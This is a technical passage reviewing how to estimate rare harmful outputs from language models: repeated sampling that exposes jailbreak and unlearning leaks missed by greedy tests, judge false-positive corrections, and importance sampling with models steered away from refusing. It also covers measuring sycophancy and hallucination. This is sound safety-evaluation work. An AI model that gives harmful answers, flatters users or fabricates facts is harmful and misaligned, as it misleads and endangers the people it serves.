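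Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. Under sampling, the upper bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 samples, a bound that high requires at least about 80 leaking answers, so the greedy test missed leaks that occurred in at least roughly one answer in 13. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since a keyword match does not prove that the model remembers the book. Still, the matches were common enough that 1,024 samples were ample to measure them.

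A second experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Scholten and colleagues compared unlearning methods on one question and found pairs of methods that leaked equally under greedy decoding but had very different distributions of leakage across 1,024 samples. For two older methods, though, the greedy score matched the average score of the sampled answers across the dataset and missed only the spread around that average.

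They also sampled answers to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set, using three small models and HarmBench's judge. The models generally looked robust under greedy decoding, but sampling showed that none was. All of these experiments used top-p truncation at 0.9, so the bounds cover only the truncated distribution. A user who samples without truncation could face a higher risk.

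Cheng, Huang and Wang later extended the approach in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning* by querying an unlearned model with many rewordings of a question and sampling several answers to each. This addresses a limitation that Scholten and colleagues acknowledge, that their guarantees hold only for the exact wording tested. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao et al. (2025) extend the approach to training with RePULSe, a method that learns to find a model's undesirable outputs and then lowers their probability. They report a better trade-off between average quality and the probability of bad outputs than standard reinforcement learning achieves.

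The proofs assume what Scholten and colleagues call a perfect oracle, a judge that never errs. With a real judge, the bounds still hold, but they limit the probability that the judge flags an answer, which can be very different from the probability that the answer is harmful.

### Why false positives dominate at low rates

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. If it flags a share TPR of harmful answers (the true positive rate, or sensitivity) and a share FPR of harmless ones (the false positive rate), then the share of all answers it flags is

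$$\text{flagged rate} = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot p + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1-p).$$

A judge that misses 10% of harmful answers makes the estimate 10% too low, whatever the true rate $p$. False positives instead add a nearly fixed amount, so they distort the estimate most when harmful answers are rare. If the judge flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it adds about 0.0001 to the estimate. This is trivial when the true rate is 10%, but it doubles the estimate when the true rate is 0.0001 and makes it about 100 times too high when the true rate is one in a million.

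More sampling narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias caused by judge errors. Counting the questions with at least one flagged answer makes the problem worse, because each extra sample is another chance for a false flag. If the errors are independent, the probability that a perfectly safe question gets at least one false flag in $K$ answers is $1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^K$, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. With an FPR of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 samples per question, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on about 63% of the questions.

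Ordinary validation can't detect an error rate that small. Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT judge on 1,361 answers. Even if all of those answers had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate at 0.22%, or 22 in 10,000.

### Could judge errors explain the repeated-sampling results?

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges can be wrong, but they report no human check, in the main text or the appendices, of the answers flagged in their 10,000-sample test. One appendix includes an answer from Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.75 by the judge, that starts with a warning that forging identity documents is illegal and then begins to list the steps. That verdict looks correct, but it covers only one answer.

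Olmo-3-7B had at least one flagged answer on 17.9% of the questions, which limits how high the judge's false positive rate (FPR) could be. Suppose the judge has the same FPR on every harmless answer and its errors are independent. Even if every one of Olmo's flags were false, the rate would satisfy $1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^{10{,}000} = 0.179$, which gives about 0.00002, or one error in 50,000. A much higher rate would have produced more flagged questions than Angell and colleagues observed. Chance variation over 313 questions could raise the limit to about 0.000026.

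The limit comes from Olmo's answers, and another model may phrase its refusals and partial answers in ways that lead to more judging errors. If the same limit applied to the other models, most of their results would still hold. The next table shows the false positive rate that would produce each result if none of the answers were harmful.

| Model | Questions flagged | False positive rate that would explain all of them |
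|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |

All of these rates are low by the usual standards for a judge. The judge would have to err about seven times as often on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Olmo's to explain the whole difference between them. Errors alone are an implausible explanation for Llama-3.2-1B, because the judge flagged 16.6% of its greedy answers, and a judge that errs once in 1,900 answers would almost never flag that many by mistake.

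The assumption of uniform errors is also doubtful, because a judge's mistakes depend on the text. A judge probably never flags a one-line refusal but may repeatedly flag a certain kind of evasive answer. Concentrated errors affect fewer questions. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the answers to five questions and none elsewhere, its average false positive rate would be 0.16%, about 80 times the Olmo limit, but the errors would affect only 1.6% of questions. So Olmo's 17.9% rules out a high average error rate only if the errors are spread evenly.

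Beyer and colleagues offer evidence that judges score models inconsistently. They ran two common judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, on 5,269,564 answers and compared the resulting success rates. The gap between the judges varied by up to 24% across models and up to 25% across attacks, even though all four models were derived from the same Mistral 7B. This disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, but it means a judge's accuracy on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

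### One set of answers, three success rates

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge can matter after repeated sampling. In the study, Llama 2-7B answered each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench 100 times at temperature 0.8, with no jailbreak. The study then counted the requests with at least one successful answer, using three automated judges and an informal human reading.

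| Judge | What counts as success | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | No listed refusal phrase appears | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Risk score above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric | Combined score above 0.5 | 50% |
| Informal manual reading | The reader's own judgment | about 42% |

In the study's main benchmark, which took one answer per request, all three automated judges gave the same model a harmful-answer rate of 0% on the same unmodified requests. Repeated sampling therefore seems to have exposed harmful answers that the benchmark missed, but estimates of how many requests produced them range from under half to all. Some of the answers counted as successes by keyword matching were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

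The manual figure is the best guide available, but it is weak. The reader applied a subjective standard, and nobody had validated Qwen3-30B as a judge for this task. According to the study, the reader mostly agreed with Qwen3 on the requests it had marked as successes. With 50 requests, the 95% interval around 42% runs from about 28% to 57%, so the sample of requests adds as much uncertainty as the choice between the last two rows.

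Small error rates can produce gaps like these. If 21 of the 50 requests really received a harmful answer, and Qwen3 flagged those 21 and four others, then it wrongly flagged four of the 29 requests with no harmful answer. With 100 answers per request, that corresponds to about one error per 700 harmless answers. The same calculation for the classifier, which flagged 40 requests, gives about one error per 90 harmless answers.

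The judges' errors also depend on the style of the answers, so no single adjustment factor could reconcile the judges. In the main benchmark, an attack that translates requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under Qwen3. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. An attack based on fictional scenarios had a higher success rate under Qwen3 (37.3%) than under the classifier (0%).

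### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, the formula for the flagged rate can be solved for the true rate. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate:

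$$\hat p = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's answers. On a human-labelled calibration set, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The corrected rate of harmful answers is $(0.12-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)$, or about 8.2%. At that rate, the judge would correctly flag 7.4% of all answers (90% of 8.2%) and wrongly flag 4.6% (5% of the remaining 91.8%), which add up to the observed 12%.

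The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, so the corrected figure needs a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval and a method for narrowing it by choosing how to divide the human labels between harmful and harmless examples. When harm is rare, almost all the calibration uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so most of the labels should go to harmless answers.

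The same formula applies to whole questions. If the judge's error rate for every model equals the Olmo limit, 17.9% of safe questions get a false flag after 10,000 answers. If the judge also flags every question with a truly harmful answer, the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B becomes $(0.740-0.179)/(1-0.179)$, or about 68%. Qwen2.5-7B falls from 63.9% to 56%, and Phi-4 from 27.1% to 11%. The conclusion about Llama barely changes, but more than half of Phi-4's flagged questions could be errors. These estimates depend on the judge erring equally often on each model, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies as the condition for reusing one calibration set across models. The alternative it considers, PPI++, avoids this assumption by requiring human labels on answers from the model under test.

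At low rates, the correction fails when there are too few labels. Suppose a judge flags 3 answers in 10,000, and that it also flagged two of 10,000 answers that people had labelled harmless. With a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is about 0.0001. But two false flags in 10,000 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0.00002 to 0.0007. Across that range, the corrected rate falls from 0.0003 to a negative number.

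Corrected rates can be negative in practice too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommendation systems name items that exist in a given catalogue, applied the correction to several datasets. The corrected rates for Amazon products were plausible. For the film dataset MovieLens, the study estimated specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

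*Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a 0% rate from a judge cannot bound the true rate without human data. The study examined a judge that monitored automated transaction agents and reported no failures in a batch where people had found some. If a judge flags none of 10,000 answers, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the flagged rate at 0.0003. The limit on the rate of actual harm is that figure divided by the judge's sensitivity, so it can't be calculated unless someone has measured the sensitivity. For a judge that catches one harmful answer in five, the limit is 0.0015.

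### Reading the flagged answers

When harmful answers are rare, a person can read the answers the judge flagged instead of estimating its tiny false positive rate. If the judge flags 20 answers in 10,000 and the reader confirms five as harmful, the rate of confirmed harmful answers is 0.0005, with a 95% interval of about 0.00016 to 0.0012. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for any new attack or defence, and say this is most needed for tests with many attempts per question. The choice of examples matters, because 100 answers drawn at random from a model with a flagged rate of one in 10,000 would almost certainly include no flagged answer.

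Checking flagged answers by hand takes little work compared with the sampling. Across the five models that Angell and colleagues tested, about 880 pairs of model and question had at least one flagged answer. A reader could find out how many of those pairs really produced a harmful answer by reading one flagged answer from each, continuing to the next only if that one is harmless. For Olmo, the reader would start with 56 answers.

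Finding the harmful answers that the judge missed requires reading unflagged answers. The rule of three applies again here, so even if 3,000 unflagged answers all turn out to be harmless, as many as one in 1,000 could still be harmful. If the judge gives graded scores, a reader would probably find misses faster among answers just below the cut-off. Turning that count into an overall rate would also require knowing how many answers fell in that range and how many misses lay outside it.

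## Importance sampling for rare harmful answers

Measuring a one-in-10,000 risk by sampling directly from the model takes about a million samples, because nearly all of them are refusals. In importance sampling, the tester instead draws answers from an altered version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A few hundred answers can be enough, provided the altered model gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it doesn't, the estimate can be far too low with no visible sign of the error.

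Importance sampling is much older than language models. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces its use for small probabilities back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950. Angell and colleagues apply the technique to harmful answers.

### The estimator

The model under test is the target, and the altered version is the proposal model. For a question $c$, the target gives answer $x$ with probability $p(x \mid c)$ and the proposal gives it with probability $q(x \mid c)$. Multiplying and dividing each term in the sum for query risk by $q$ leaves the sum unchanged:

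$$Q(c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,h(x; c) = \sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x; c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(\cdot \mid c)}[w(x)\,h(x; c)],$$

where $h$ is the judge's verdict and $w(x) = p(x \mid c)/q(x \mid c)$ is the weight of the answer. The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, so a tester can estimate it by drawing $k$ of them:

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i; c).$$

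If the proposal is 400 times as likely as the target to give a certain harmful answer, that answer turns up 400 times too often, so each occurrence counts as 1/400. Harmless answers count as zero.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated runs equals the true query risk. This requires the proposal to give non-zero probability to every harmful answer that the target could give (the support condition). Angell and colleagues also require this for harmless answers, but Hesterberg requires it only for answers that contribute to the sum. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a proposal that samples without truncation meets the condition. Top-p truncation of the proposal could violate the condition. Any harmful answer containing a token that truncation removed would never be sampled, so the estimate would stay too low however many samples the tester drew.

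A non-zero probability can still be far too small to be useful. The error of the estimate depends on how the weights vary:

$$\text{relative standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[w^2 h]}{Q^2} - 1\right)}.$$

The ideal proposal makes this error zero. It gives only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target gives them:

$$q^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,h(x; c)}{Q(c)}.$$

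Every weight then equals $Q(c)$, and a single draw gives the exact answer. The tester can't build this proposal directly, because its formula contains $Q(c)$, the quantity to be estimated. But it shows that a good proposal should produce harmful answers often and keep their relative frequencies close to the target's. The second requirement is harder to meet and to check.

### A worked example

Suppose the target has a query risk of 0.0001 on some question, the proposal gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and all the harmful answers have the same weight. That weight must be $0.0001/0.2$, or 0.0005. In 500 draws from the proposal, about 100 answers are harmful, so the estimate is about $100 \times 0.0005/500 = 0.0001$.

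The only randomness left is in the number of harmful answers, which varies around 100. The relative error is $\sqrt{0.8/(0.2 \times 500)}$, or about 9%. Brute force with 500 samples has a relative error of about 450%. It would find no harmful answer in 95% of runs, and in the other 5% its estimate would be at least 0.002, 20 times too high. To match the 9% error, brute force would need 1.25 million samples, 2,500 times as many.

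In practice, the weights are not equal, but the method still works when they vary to some extent. If the standard deviation of the harmful answers' weights were three times their average, the error with 500 samples would rise from 9% to about 31%.

Angell and colleagues use the plain estimate, which divides by the number of draws, $k$. An alternative is to divide by the sum of all $k$ weights, which rarely equals exactly $k$. Hesterberg compared the two in a small simulation, using 40 draws to estimate a probability of 1% in the tail of a bell curve. With a proposal centred on the edge of the tail, the plain estimate had a mean squared error 36 times smaller than brute force. Dividing by the sum of the weights did worse than brute force, because that estimate also depended on the weights of draws outside the tail.

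### When the proposal misses one kind of harmful answer

Now suppose the target gives two kinds of harmful answer to the question, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal gives the first kind 20% of the time, as before, but the second kind only once in 100,000 draws.

| Kind of harmful answer | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |
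| Second | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 5 |

The support condition holds and the estimate is unbiased, so its average over all runs equals the true risk. But 99.5% of 500-sample runs contain no answer of the second kind. These runs give an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true risk, and the error calculated from their own samples is only about 9%, so a tester would have no reason to doubt the result. The remaining 0.5% of runs contain an answer of the second kind, which adds $5/500$, or 0.01, to the estimate and makes it about 100 times the true risk.

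The true relative error in this example, averaged over all possible runs, is about 707%, which is worse than brute force at 450%. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. A language model with a cap on answer length has finitely many possible answers, so the variance is finite, but it can still be very large.

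Statisticians know this failure well. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) describe a sampler that produces many instances of the rare event, with moderate weights and a well-behaved sample variance, but has not yet drawn any from the region that holds most of the event's probability. They show that, for sums of random variables, a poor proposal with too few samples estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the one of interest. In the example above, the smaller event is a harmful answer of the first kind.

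*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a numerical example in which the rare event is a draw from a bell curve that lands about four or more standard deviations from the centre, on either side. The proposal is the same curve shifted to the right-hand threshold. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly include none from the left-hand tail, so it underestimates the event's probability by about 46%. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version for similar two-sided events in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, which concerns the safety of machines such as self-driving cars. They show that the estimate settles near the probability of one side, while the measured error stays small.

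Harmful answers from a language model could easily have this structure. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's answer about forged documents opened with a legal warning. A proposal whose refusals are suppressed might comply immediately and rarely write the warning, so it would give many harmful answers but few like the target's.

The usual diagnostics do not reliably detect the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance there is a fixed number of samples, the same for every sampling problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance, although the number of samples needed can be arbitrarily large. The fixed number in their proof is astronomically high, so the result is a point of principle. They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total instead, but they also construct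 a counterexample to this test. The test fails in the same way on the two-kinds example. A typical run gives an underestimate but passes the test, because its 100 harmful answers have equal weights and the largest share is only 1%. The share rises above 99% only in the rare run that includes the second kind, which gives an overestimate.

A tester who has found even one harmful answer from the target by brute force can also check the proposal by calculating that answer's weight under it. In the example, half of the target's harmful answers are of the second kind and have a weight of 5, 20,000 times the weight of the first kind, so one harmful answer would have an even chance of exposing the flaw. Angell and colleagues' 10,000-sample runs contain harmful answers for most of the questions in the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, so this check would need no new sampling for those questions.

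An importance sampling estimate is never negative and its average is the true risk, so it can exceed 20 times the true risk in at most 5% of runs. Dividing an estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the query risk, however bad the proposal. There is no matching upper bound, which a developer would need to show that a model is safe.

### How Angell and colleagues build a proposal

Their pipeline starts with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations as it runs to make a chosen behaviour more or less likely, without further training. For harmful questions, they steer the target away from refusing, and a strength setting controls how far. Stronger steering reduces the variance by making harmful answers more common, but it also increases the variance by moving the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights more uneven.

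Steering harder would gain little in the worked example. Raising the share of harmful answers from 20% to 80% would cut the 500-sample error from 9% to about 2% if the weights stayed equal. But if the extra steering made the proposal miss a kind of harmful answer, the error could grow to several hundred per cent.

The mismatch between the proposal and the target gets worse for long answers, because an answer's weight is a product over its tokens and small differences at each token compound. Two further settings bring the proposal back towards the target.

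**Mixing** blends the steered model $q_\phi$ with the target at every token:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, c) = (1-\alpha)\,q_\phi(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, c) + \alpha\,p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, c).$$

When $\alpha$ is above zero, the mixture can produce any token that the target can, which guarantees the support condition. Mixing also usually makes the weights less extreme, which reduces the variance. But it partly restores the target's tendency to refuse at each step, so fewer answers are harmful.

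**Switching** uses the steered model for the first few tokens and the target for the rest. Because the target generates the later tokens, their probability ratios are all 1 and only the opening affects the weight. This removes most of the compounding. Switching works best when the opening determines whether the model complies. If the target often returns to refusing after the switch, many samples are wasted.

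The table shows how the number of steered tokens affects an answer's weight. The middle column gives the weight if each token is 5% more likely under the target than under the proposal. The last column gives the largest weight that token-by-token mixing allows when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Steered tokens | Weight with a 5% difference per token | Largest possible weight with mixing at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
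| 10 | 1.6 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 11 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 200 | about 17,000 | about $10^{60}$ |

Mixing at each token caps the weight at $(1/\alpha)^T$ for $T$ tokens, which is too large to be useful for a long answer. Hesterberg's defensive mixture instead draws the entire answer from the target with probability $\lambda$ and from the other distribution otherwise, so the weight never exceeds $1/\lambda$, whatever the answer's length. For a rare event, this keeps the variance below roughly $1/\lambda$ times that of brute-force sampling. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the method would need at most about ten times as many samples as brute force, and far fewer in a good case.

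With a defensive mixture, a typical 500-sample run would still miss the second kind of answer in the two-kinds example, because only a tenth of the draws would come from the target, which gives that kind once in 20,000 tries. The cap on the weights limits the error from worse mismatches between the proposal and the target. If the proposal gave the second kind once in a billion draws, its weight would be 50,000 without the cap, and a 500-sample run that drew one would estimate the query risk as 100, which is impossible for a probability. With the cap, the same run would give about 0.02.

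### Choosing the settings with the cross-entropy method

Steering strength, the mixing coefficient and the switching point define a grid of possible proposals. Angell and colleagues choose among them with the cross-entropy method, a standard tool in rare-event simulation. It looks for the proposal closest to the ideal one, where distance means the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(q^* \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q^*}\left[\ln\frac{q^*(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\right].$$

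The average runs over the ideal proposal, which nobody can sample from, so the method estimates it by importance sampling too. Angell and colleagues generate a batch of answers, picking the settings at random for each one. They then score every point $\phi$ on the grid by

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i; c)\,\ln q_\phi(x_i \mid c),$$

where $w$ compares the target with the random-settings model that produced the answer. The score is low when the proposal gives high probability to the harmful answers that the target is most likely to give. Scoring a new point takes one pass through the model for each stored answer and no new sampling. Angell and colleagues carried out this selection on 10% of the StrongREJECT questions for each target model, then used the single winning proposal for every question. That saves a great deal of work, but a proposal that is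 good on average can suit a particular question badly.

Chatterjee and Diaconis justify this measure of distance by showing that estimating a rare event takes roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the divergence above, if the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. For brute force on a risk of 0.0001, it gives 10,000 samples, the number at which one harmful answer is expected. For the worked example with equal weights, it gives five.

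In the two-kinds example, the logarithms of the weights do not cluster, and the formula gives about 350 samples. Even with 500, a tester would get half the true risk almost every time. This happens because a criterion that averages the logarithms of weights dampens the influence of rare, large weights, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains. The paper also gives a case in which the divergence is finite but the mean squared error is infinite. Angell and colleagues describe their search as minimising the variance of the estimate, but strictly it minimises the divergence, and a proposal with a low divergence can have a high variance.

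A tester can still use the criterion to avoid a bad proposal if the selection batch contains the relevant answers. In the two-kinds example, the tester could compare the original proposal with an alternative that gives fewer harmful answers but covers the second kind better.

| | Original proposal | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers of the first kind | 20% | 5% |
| Harmful answers of the second kind | 0.001% | 0.1% |
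| Divergence from the ideal | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| True relative error with 500 samples | 707% | 71% |

The divergence correctly favours the alternative, even though it produces harmful answers only a quarter as often. But if the selection batch contained no answers of the second kind, the estimated score would depend on the first kind alone, and the original proposal would be rated better. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method carries this risk whenever the family of proposals is too narrow or the search does not converge. A grid of copies of one model, steered differently but all in the same direction, may be too narrow.

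Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to make an unsafe version of a model. Versions made in different ways would probably miss different answers, so similar estimates from two unrelated proposals would be better evidence than a small error from either.

### Agreement with brute force

The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT questions and the same five models as the repeated-sampling experiment. For each question, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the selected proposal and compared the resulting estimate with a brute-force estimate from 10,000 answers. The two estimates roughly agreed for most questions. Importance sampling also needed fewer samples than ordinary sampling from the target to get close to the brute-force estimate.

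Angell and colleagues say that importance sampling matches brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 0.0001. The 10- to 20-fold saving is the 10,000 reference samples divided by the 500 to 1,000 that importance sampling used. It doesn't include the answers generated to select the proposal, although that work is shared across 313 questions. Unlike brute force, importance sampling also has to calculate each harmful answer's probability under both models.

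They checked the selection step separately. For each target, they compared the chosen proposal with others of various steering strengths, using 500 samples. The chosen one had the lowest mean squared error against the brute-force estimates for all five models. This supports the selection method, but perhaps only for common harm. If they squared the differences between the probabilities themselves, as their description suggests, the questions with high risks would decide which proposal won. A 10% error on a question with a risk of 0.5 adds 0.0025 to the total squared error, while estimating a risk of 0.0001 as zero adds only 0.00000001.

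In another comparison, importance sampling with 500 samples gave non-zero estimates for considerably more questions than brute force with 1,000. This helps developers find questions that deserve attention. It is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a single harmful answer from the proposal makes an estimate non-zero, however small that answer's weight.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

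Angell and colleagues also tested the method on harmless questions that may get a bad answer. They looked at sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and hallucination, or making up facts. In one sycophancy question, the user says that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated and asks whether the model agrees. One hallucination question is about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist.

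Angell and colleagues used two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 20 questions for each trait. They steered the models towards the trait instead of away from refusal. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted only if it scored at least 50 on both. The coherence requirement matters because strong steering can make a model produce nonsense, which the judge might otherwise score as a hallucination.

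Importance sampling matched the 10,000-sample reference at least as closely as brute force did at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait in both models. This is expected, since brute force already estimates common behaviour well.

The test shows that the method isn't limited to refusals, but it covers only a small and unusual set of questions. Previous researchers wrote these questions to lead a model into the trait. Angell and colleagues explain that they needed questions with a risk high enough to measure by brute force. An ordinary question has a negligible chance of getting a sycophantic answer, and they leave estimates for ordinary use to future work.

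### What 10,000 reference samples can confirm

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference estimates are noisy at risks near 0.0001. They also exclude every question whose brute-force estimate is zero, which makes the reference too high for the rare risks that remain. The next table shows the size of this bias.

| True query risk | Chance that the question stays in the comparison | Average reference estimate if it stays |
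|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 63% | 0.00016 |
| 0.00001 | 9.5% | 0.0001 |
| 0.000001 | 1% | 0.0001 |

A question with a true risk of one in 100,000 is included in the comparison only if a harmful answer happens to turn up, and its reference estimate is then at least ten times too high. An accurate importance-sampling estimate would therefore look at least ten times too low, as would an inaccurate one that had missed most of the harmful answers. The comparison therefore can't be used to check importance sampling at the low risks for which brute force is impractical.

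If the reference came from the same samples as the count of flagged questions, the comparison would exclude about 680 of the 1,565 model-question pairs (44%) because their brute-force estimate was zero. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model by the earlier count, the comparison would include only 56 of 313 questions.

A smaller problem is how the convergence chart treats the estimates of zero that brute force gives at low sample sizes. The chart uses the logarithm of the ratio between an estimate and the reference. Zero has no logarithm, so Angell and colleagues replace all estimates below 0.000001 with that value. If the reference is 0.001, an estimate of zero then counts as wrong by a factor of 1,000, whereas with a floor of 0.0001 it would count as wrong by a factor of ten. Importance sampling would probably still do better with a higher floor, but the size of its advantage depends partly on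 that choice.

The method may still perform well at low risks. It may even reduce sampling by far more than the claimed 10 to 20 times, as in the worked example, where the reduction was 2,500-fold, but a reference of 10,000 samples is too small to show this. The evidence for the method is good at risks of about one in 1,000 and above, where the reference has an error of about 30% or less. At one in 10,000 the evidence is suggestive, since the agreement across many questions would be hard to explain if most estimates were badly wrong. A convincing test at that level would take a million brute-force samples on each of a few questions.

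Some published estimates are far too small for any such test. For one StrongREJECT question about demeaning a person because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimate a query risk of $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, or 5 in a trillion. At that rate, brute-force sampling would produce an average of one harmful answer per 200 billion samples. If 10,000 samples were all harmless, they would only put the risk below 0.0003, which is 60 million times higher than the estimate. The estimate may be close to the true risk, but the steered model may also have produced harmful answers that Phi-4 would practically never give and missed the ones that make up most of Phi-4's real risk.

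The estimate for the same question is exactly 0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The true probability can't be 0, because the model gives every token some probability. The judge probably flagged none of the proposal's answers. Estimates this low suggest that the sampling found no substantial risk, but they aren't a sound basis for ranking one model above another.

Judge errors also affect the two methods differently. In the worked example, the proposal produces harmless answers 80% of the time and the target nearly always does, so a typical harmless answer has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flagged one such answer in a sample of 500, the error would add about 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true risk. A tester should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

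### Access to the model, and longer outputs

Steering requires access to the target's internal activations, so only the developer or someone else with the weights can use this pipeline. Outside testers can use it on open-weight models but not on most commercial ones. Angell and colleagues suggest a version for testers who can supply the start of an answer and see the model's token probabilities. Testers who receive only text still could not use it.

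The published tests cover single questions to models that answer directly. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Angell and colleagues give a formula for this case, in which the weight covers both the reasoning $r$ and the answer $a$, while the judge reads only the answer:

$$Q(c) = \mathbb{E}_{(r,a) \sim q(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\frac{p(r, a \mid c)}{q(r, a \mid c)}\,h(a; c)\right].$$

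They have not tested it, citing the compute required. The formula is correct, but long reasoning makes the weights harder to control. If the two models' probabilities differ by just 0.2% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 5,000-token output reaches about 22,000. Switching back to the target early would prevent this, but would leave thousands of tokens in which the target could still refuse.

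For conversations, the proposed estimator multiplies the weights of all the model's turns and uses a simulated user to write the replies. The same simulator responds to both models, so its probabilities cancel out of the weights. This extension is also untested. It would estimate the risk of a harmful conversation with the simulated user, which could differ greatly from the risk with real users.

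## Other estimators of rare outputs

Importance sampling works well only with a good proposal model, and steering a model into a useful proposal requires access to its activations. Researchers have tried other ways to estimate probabilities that are too small for brute-force sampling. Some methods extrapolate from conditions in which the behaviour is common. Others concentrate the sampling on unfinished answers that look likely to become harmful. An early study of this problem in language models examined outputs much simpler than harmful answers.

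### Rare tokens and random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to small language models and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's most probable next token. Decoding was greedy, so each input had one fixed output and all the randomness came from the inputs. The quantity to estimate was

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[M(x) = t],$$

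where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $M(x)$ is the token the model picks and $t$ is the target token. Query risk is the reverse case, with a fixed question and a random answer.

Because the setting was simple, Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words and tokens from Python code. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 model runs, so few that brute-force sampling would produce a given target token less than once on average.

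Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. The first uses gradients to find which tokens at each position raise the target's logit, then samples those tokens more often, treating the positions as independent. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that make the target likely, such as when the last two input tokens must match. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

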